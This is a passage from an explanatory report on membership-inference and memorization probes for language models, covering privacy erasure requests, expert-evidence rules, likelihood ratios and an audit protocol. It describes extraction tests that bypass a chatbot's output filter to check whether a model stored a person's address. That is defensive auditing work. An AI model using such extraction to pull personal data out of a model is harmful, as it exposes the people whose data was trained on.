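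Their standard suits an attacker who needs to be sure, but it is stricter than the EDPB's. If a flag raises the chance that someone was a patient at an addiction clinic from 10 to 30 percent, the risk to that person is hard to call insignificant. They also count a model as not overfitted if its average accuracy is at most 10 percentage points higher on training data than on new data, but the favorite numbers example shows that rare details can leak even when training stops at the best average performance. They are right, though, that failed or weak membership attacks shouldn't be the main measure of privacy. The Hamburg authority adds that even a successful attack reveals only that the data was used, not that the model stores it. A developer concerned that a model will disclose an address should test whether it does.

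### A request to erase an address

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot's developer to erase her home address, which a local news site once published. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) covers such requests. The developer can ask her for the URL of the web page and any prompts she thinks reveal her address. If the training data still exists, the developer can search it first and then test the model. The developer also has to check whether the chatbot found the address through a web search, in which case the model may not contain it.

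Suppose the developer finds the page in the training data, asks the chatbot for the address in a hundred ways, and gets only refusals and wrong answers. This result is decent evidence that ordinary users won't receive the address. However, the result may be due to a filter, which would not stop someone who had the weights.

An extraction attempt should therefore bypass the filter. The developer can give the model the article up to the point where the address begins, then compare the probability of the real address with those of, for example, 999 others in the same town. If the real address ranks 430th, the model shows no sign of having stored it with that prompt. If it ranks first, the model has probably memorized it, provided nothing in the article points to the street. A failed attempt is stronger evidence that the model hasn't stored the address when the developer has tried more context,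 since a name alone often isn't enough to elicit a stored detail.

Suppose a probe flags the article as memorized. It may be responding to the site's standard wording or to a quoted agency report, and its score doesn't show whether the model stores the house number. If the developer has already tried to make the model unlearn the page, the score could also stay high after the address is gone. The developer still can't ignore the flag, because it has to show that the address is absent. It should try longer prompts, other versions of the article and searches that tolerate small differences. It would need to run the extraction tests even if the probe's result were negative, because a probe can miss stored text entirely.

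The developer should use the extraction result to decide whether to treat the address as stored in the model. If thorough attempts fail and the probe is still positive, it remains uncertain whether the model stored the address. The developer should then follow the CNIL's sensible approach and tell the woman that it used her data for training and that the model may have stored it.

The evidence needed also depends on the remedy. Removing the page from the training data and blocking the address in the chatbot's output are easy enough to do without any evidence of memorization. For output filters, the CNIL prefers general rules that keep out personal data to a list of people who have objected, because such a list can help an attacker identify them. Retraining is the most effective remedy but can be extremely expensive, so the CNIL weighs its cost against the sensitivity of the data and the harm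 that disclosure could do. A developer could normally refuse a politician who wants to be removed from a model that correctly describes the politician's public offices. If the woman is hiding from a violent former partner and an extraction attempt has produced her address, the case for retraining is strong, but a probe score alone would not justify it. The developer has one month to respond, or up to three for complex requests, and if retraining takes longer, the CNIL accepts a filter in the meantime.

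## Would a memorization probe be accepted as expert evidence?

Suppose a newspaper sues an AI developer in a US federal court for training a model on an article from 2015. The model's weights are public, so the newspaper's expert can record its attention weights and run a classifier like AttenMIA on them. The expert trained the classifier on another model, whose training data is known, and it flags the article. The expert reports that the method finds 87.9 percent of training texts on a standard benchmark and wrongly flags only 1 percent of other texts, and concludes that the developer almost certainly used the article. No court appears to have ruled on a report like this, but US law has detailed rules on whether a jury may hear it.

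### The report under Rule 702

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony. RumbergerKirk's *No Sea Changes to See Here in 2023 Amendment to Rule 702*, a law firm's commentary, gives the current text. The witness must be a qualified expert, and the party calling the witness must show that each of these is more likely true than not:

1. The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
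2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

Courts judge reliability using factors from *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), part of a manual for federal judges, lists them as testing, error rate, peer review, standards and general acceptance.

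Researchers have tested AttenMIA, but the test doesn't fit this case. The expert's figures come from WikiMIA, where the classifier may have learned only to recognize older texts, such as an article from 2015. Slonski's 99.9 percent would be no better as evidence in court, because it measures how often a probe agrees with the neuron that labeled its data. The National Academies raise a similar concern about forensic examiners who check each other's work, because agreement between two examiners mostly shows that a result is repeatable, not accurate.

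The error rate is the biggest problem. The official note to the 2023 amendment advises judges to obtain an estimate of a forensic method's known or potential error rate where possible. The expert has a rate for Wikipedia excerpts but none for newspaper articles from 2015. Zhang and colleagues would accept only a rate from models trained without this article, but a judge need not be that strict. The error rate on comparable articles that the developer certainly didn't use would be a reasonable substitute, but the expert hasn't measured that either.

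These probes have no accepted protocol. The expert can choose the layers, the threshold, the length of the excerpt and the comparison texts, and any of these choices can change the result. Peer review and general acceptance don't help the newspaper much. Researchers have examined membership inference thoroughly and have often warned against using it this way. Many accept probes as a tool for studying what a model represents, but that doesn't mean they accept one as proof that a developer used a particular document.

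The fourth requirement of Rule 702 is also a problem, because the expert fitted the classifier on one model and applied it to another. The newspaper has to show that its method transfers, but the expert offers no evidence that it does. On diffusion models, a transferred classifier that used only attention measurements performed close to chance.

A judge can admit expert evidence, exclude it or admit it with limits. The National Academies cite a 2019 ruling in *United States v. Tibbs*, in which the court let a firearms examiner testify only that a gun could not be excluded as the source of a cartridge case, not that it was the source. A similar limit here would allow the newspaper's expert to testify that the score is consistent with training on the article. But if the article's date could explain the score equally well, that testimony wouldn't help the jury, and excluding it would make more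 sense. The developer would face the same objections if it offered a low probe score as proof that it had not used the article.

### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 applies to the probe because a human expert presents it. Federal rulemakers have proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same standards when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the program but can't explain it. They published the proposal for comment in August 2025 and received mixed responses. According to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), the committee revised the draft in May 2026 but decided not to advance it before hearing from technical experts.

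At that point the rule was at least three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary, as LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it. Utah has gone ahead with its own Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, although most of the judges its rules committee surveyed suggested waiting for the federal rules. Utah Courts' *URE Meeting Minutes 04 14 26* (2026) describe the new rule as largely a restatement of the state's Rule 702.

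The newspaper's case wouldn't change much if the federal rule took effect, because its expert would still testify under Rule 702. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin agrees that the existing rules make experts show that their AI tools are reliable, according to the abstract of his article reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He sees a gap only where other witnesses repeat an AI system's statements, which he would treat as hearsay.

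The draft's explanatory note is still useful because it lists what a judge should consider about an AI system, including whether anyone has validated it in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether the opponent knows enough about how it works. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, courts should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this with validation studies that show a low error rate. AttenMIA would need such studies because its paper gives opposite explanations of why it works.

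### German and English courts

German and English civil courts have no equivalent of the *Daubert* hearing, in which a judge decides what a jury may hear. Judges there normally decide copyright cases without a jury, so the dispute would mainly be about how much weight to give the probe.

In Germany, the court selects the expert and sets the questions. A report that one side commissions counts as part of that side's argument, not as expert evidence, though the court has to address any serious technical objection in it. The newspaper's report could therefore persuade the judges to appoint an expert, who would have to validate the method independently. The court can also decline to appoint one, as the Munich court did in the Suno case. To find that the developer used the article, the judges have to be convinced that it did, which requires more than a probability slightly above one half but less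 than absolute certainty.

In England, a party needs the court's permission to use an expert, and the court restricts expert evidence to what the case reasonably requires. An expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the side that pays them. The court can tell the two sides to share a single expert, or have their experts meet and write down where they disagree. In the newspaper's case, experts at such a meeting would probably raise the problem with the benchmark well before trial. The English civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, is close to the American one.

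### How much a flag should change a judge's mind

American rulemakers once considered a separate rule for forensic experts. According to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, it would have required a witness to state accurately, "on the basis of adequate empirical evidence", what a match between two samples means. They rejected the proposal, partly because it overlapped with Rule 702, but a probe expert should still be able to meet that requirement. Forensic scientists often express the meaning of a match as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under two competing accounts:

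$$LR = \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{the developer trained on the article})}{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{the developer did not})} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}.$$

With the expert's figures, the ratio is 87.9 divided by 1, or about 88. To use it, a judge needs a prior, the probability that the developer trained on the article in light of all the other evidence. Converted to odds, the prior combines with the ratio by multiplication:

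$$\text{odds after the flag} = \text{odds before the flag} \times LR.$$

If the prior is 1 percent, the odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 87.9 gives odds of 0.89 to 1, or a probability of 47 percent, so even after the flag, the accusation is slightly more likely to be false than true. If the prior is 50 percent, the same flag raises the probability to 99 percent.

These results depend heavily on the false positive rate, which is how often the probe flags comparable articles that the developer didn't use. The next table varies this rate and keeps the true positive rate at 87.9 percent.

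| False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | From a prior of 1% | From a prior of 10% | From a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 | 47% | 91% | 99% |
| 10% | 8.8 | 8% | 49% | 90% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2% | 16% | 64% |
| 87.9% | 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |

In the last row, the flag has no value as evidence. The newspaper's expert may have this problem if the classifier detects only the article's date. Near-duplicates similarly weaken the flag as evidence. Liu and colleagues found a likelihood ratio of 2 or less for 199 of their 200 articles when a reprint was in the training data. When they repeated the experiment with GPT-2 and Wikipedia passages, near-duplicates raised the rate of false flags from 1.4 to 81 percent.

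Even without these problems, the ratio for a single document can be small. In Banaei and colleagues' comparison of OLMo 2 with its twin, the ratio was only 3.8 at a false positive rate of 1 percent. That would raise a prior of 50 percent to 79 percent, but a prior of 1 percent to only 3.7 percent. In 2015, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes published a scale that describes ratios from 2 to 10 as weak support and from 10 to 100 as moderate support. On that scale, the newspaper's expert would have only moderate evidence even if the figure of 88 were correct.

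The expert should report the ratio and leave the prior to the court, because the prior depends on matters outside the expert's field, such as whether the developer's crawler visited the newspaper's site. The expert also has to disclose every article tested. Suppose the newspaper tested 10,000 articles. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the probe would flag about 100 by chance if the developer had trained on none of them, and about 8,790 if the developer had trained on all of them. An expert who shows the court one flagged article and leaves out 9,900 unflagged ones withholds strong evidence for the developer.

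An expert can multiply the likelihood ratio from a probe by the one from a loss test only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. A standard legal notice can cause a false alarm in both, because it is familiar and easy to predict. The expert would have to measure how often both tests flag the same article when the model wasn't trained on it, and use that to calculate a single ratio for the two tests together.

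### Searching the training data instead

Searching the training data is a much better way to determine whether it contained a text than using a likelihood ratio. In the United States, each side can demand relevant records from the other before trial if the request is proportionate to the case. Lawyers for the New York Times told a court in November 2024 that they had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on computers that OpenAI provided. A search can also make mistakes, such as missing a reformatted copy, but anyone can check a match by reading it.

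English courts can also order disclosure of relevant documents. German law has no general disclosure procedure, but section 101a of its Copyright Act lets a rights holder demand documents or inspect an item if an infringement is sufficiently likely and the claim depends on the evidence. A probe could be useful at this stage because the newspaper would only have to give the court enough reason to order an inspection, not prove that the developer used its article. An honestly calculated likelihood ratio of 9, together with signs that the crawler had visited the site, might help persuade a judge.

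Regulators have their own powers to demand access. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, to demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. This wording is probably broad enough to cover the activations. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

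The newspaper can't count on the AI Office to look for its article, though. Under the Act's recitals, the office should monitor whether developers have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, without assessing the data work by work. The office must also protect confidential information. The public summary is more useful to the newspaper, because the Commission's template is where it asks large developers to list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. If the newspaper's domain is on the list, the prior for any one of its articles should be well above 1 percent.

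Data protection authorities have stronger powers over personal data. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, they can obtain all the personal data and other information they need for their work, and can access a company's premises and equipment. An authority investigating a leaked address can therefore examine the training data as well as the model.

### When the records cannot settle it

Sometimes the training records no longer exist. In its litigation with authors, OpenAI acknowledged that it had deleted two collections of books used to train GPT-3. A US court can presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the party that lost them, but only if that party should have kept them for the case and destroyed them to keep them from the other side. If a developer deleted a dataset for ordinary reasons years before any dispute, the plaintiff may have to infer its contents from old download logs,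 employees' messages and the model itself.

Other models have no known developer. Anyone can take a published model, fine-tune it on a company's stolen customer files and upload the result under a false name. The company can download the weights and examine the activations, but it has nobody to sue and no records to search. Conditions are relatively good for an internal signal, because fine-tuning on a small dataset often leaves a strong trace and the company can compare the model with the original if the original is public. Comparing their token probabilities may be enough, so the company should try that before a probe.

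Even complete training records may not be enough to verify a claim of deletion. A developer can use them to prove that it removed a page from its training data last month, but not that a model trained last year has lost the text. Checking that requires testing the model's weights, and a probe score is informative only when compared with the score of a model that never trained on the page. Training records are also not enough to support a copyright claim that the model itself contains a work.

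### What a white-box audit would have to show

An expert who still wants to rely on a probe could make the report much stronger by following the protocol below. Each step guards against an error that earlier experiments exposed.

1. **Fix the claim in advance.** Before examining the disputed text, the expert writes down whether the claim is about membership, memorization or extractability, and which layer, threshold and excerpt length the test will use. With twenty independent settings and a false positive rate of 1 percent for each, an unused article has an 18 percent chance of at least one flag.
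2. **Test matched controls.** These should come from the same publication and period as the disputed text, and the expert must know that the developer didn't use them. If the probe flags none of 300 independent controls, the expert can be 95 percent confident that its false positive rate on such texts is below 1 percent. Several versions of one article don't count as several controls.
3. **Run a blind baseline.** The probe has to do clearly better than a text-only classifier on texts that neither one trained on.
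4. **Repeat the procedure on untrained networks.** Much of the apparent effect in Pythia-70M appeared without any training, so the expert should use many random networks and, where possible, a trained model that has not seen the disputed text.
5. **Search for near-duplicates.** The expert looks for reprints, quotations and earlier versions, and measures the false positive rate separately for unused texts with a near-duplicate in the training data. If the expert can't rule out near-duplicates of the disputed article, the report should claim only that the model saw the article or something close to it.
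6. **Calibrate on a model with known data.** The expert measures the probe's detection floor by inserting texts into the training data of an open model. If the probe will then move to another model, the expert has to measure how much accuracy it loses.
7. **Try to extract the text.** The expert calculates the probability of the passage after short and long prompts, compares it with the probability of matched passages, and samples from the model. Success is better evidence than the probe score, and the report should include failures.

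The opposing side could also set a blind test. The developer would give the expert several hundred documents of the relevant kind, and the expert would classify each as in the training data or not before seeing the answers. This would measure the error rate on the model in dispute. A developer that still had the disputed collection could search it for the article, so the test is most useful when the developer has lost that collection but kept similar ones. The test could also measure a memorization probe's error rate if the hidden answers came from thorough extraction attempts.

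None of the probes from Slonski, Rupa and Andy, LUMIA or AttenMIA has passed all seven steps. A probe that passed them still wouldn't satisfy Zhang and colleagues, but it would give a judge a measured rate on similar texts, which many forensic methods lacked when courts first admitted them.

### Enough for a lead, an inquiry or liability

How much validation an expert needs depends on what happens if the probe is wrong. A false lead wastes a few hours of extraction work, while a false finding of liability could cost a company a great deal of money. The court would also have no better evidence to correct that finding. The table grades the evidence for each use. "Liability" refers only to the factual finding, since a copyright plaintiff must also own the work and defeat any defense, such as fair use.

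| Evidence | As a lead | For a regulator's inquiry | For a finding of liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with only a benchmark score | Enough | Too weak alone | Not enough |
| Probe that passes the seven steps | Enough | Enough to request records or further tests | Only together with other evidence |
| Random canary that ranks first among a billion alternatives | Enough | Enough | Enough for membership, if the string appeared nowhere else |
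| Long verbatim extraction with little help from the prompt | Enough | Enough | Enough for memorization |
| Match in the training data | Enough | Enough | Enough for membership, but not for memorization |

A regulator can act on weaker evidence than a court because it can ask for better evidence. The AI Office has to state the legal basis and purpose of a request for information, but it doesn't have to prove an infringement first. If a validated probe flagged many patient records, a data protection authority would have good reason to demand the training data and order extraction tests. The probe's result would not justify an order to destroy the model if those tests found nothing.

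A validated probe could affect a finding of liability when the other evidence is nearly balanced. Suppose the developer's surviving logs show that it downloaded half of the newspaper's articles from 2015, but not which half. Without any other evidence, the prior for the disputed article is 50 percent. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 8.8 would raise it to 90 percent, which is enough for an American or English civil court if the judge accepts the ratio. A German court might still want more. In each country, the developer would ask how the expert accounted for reprints on other sites. If the false positive rate did not include them, the 90 percent would be too high.
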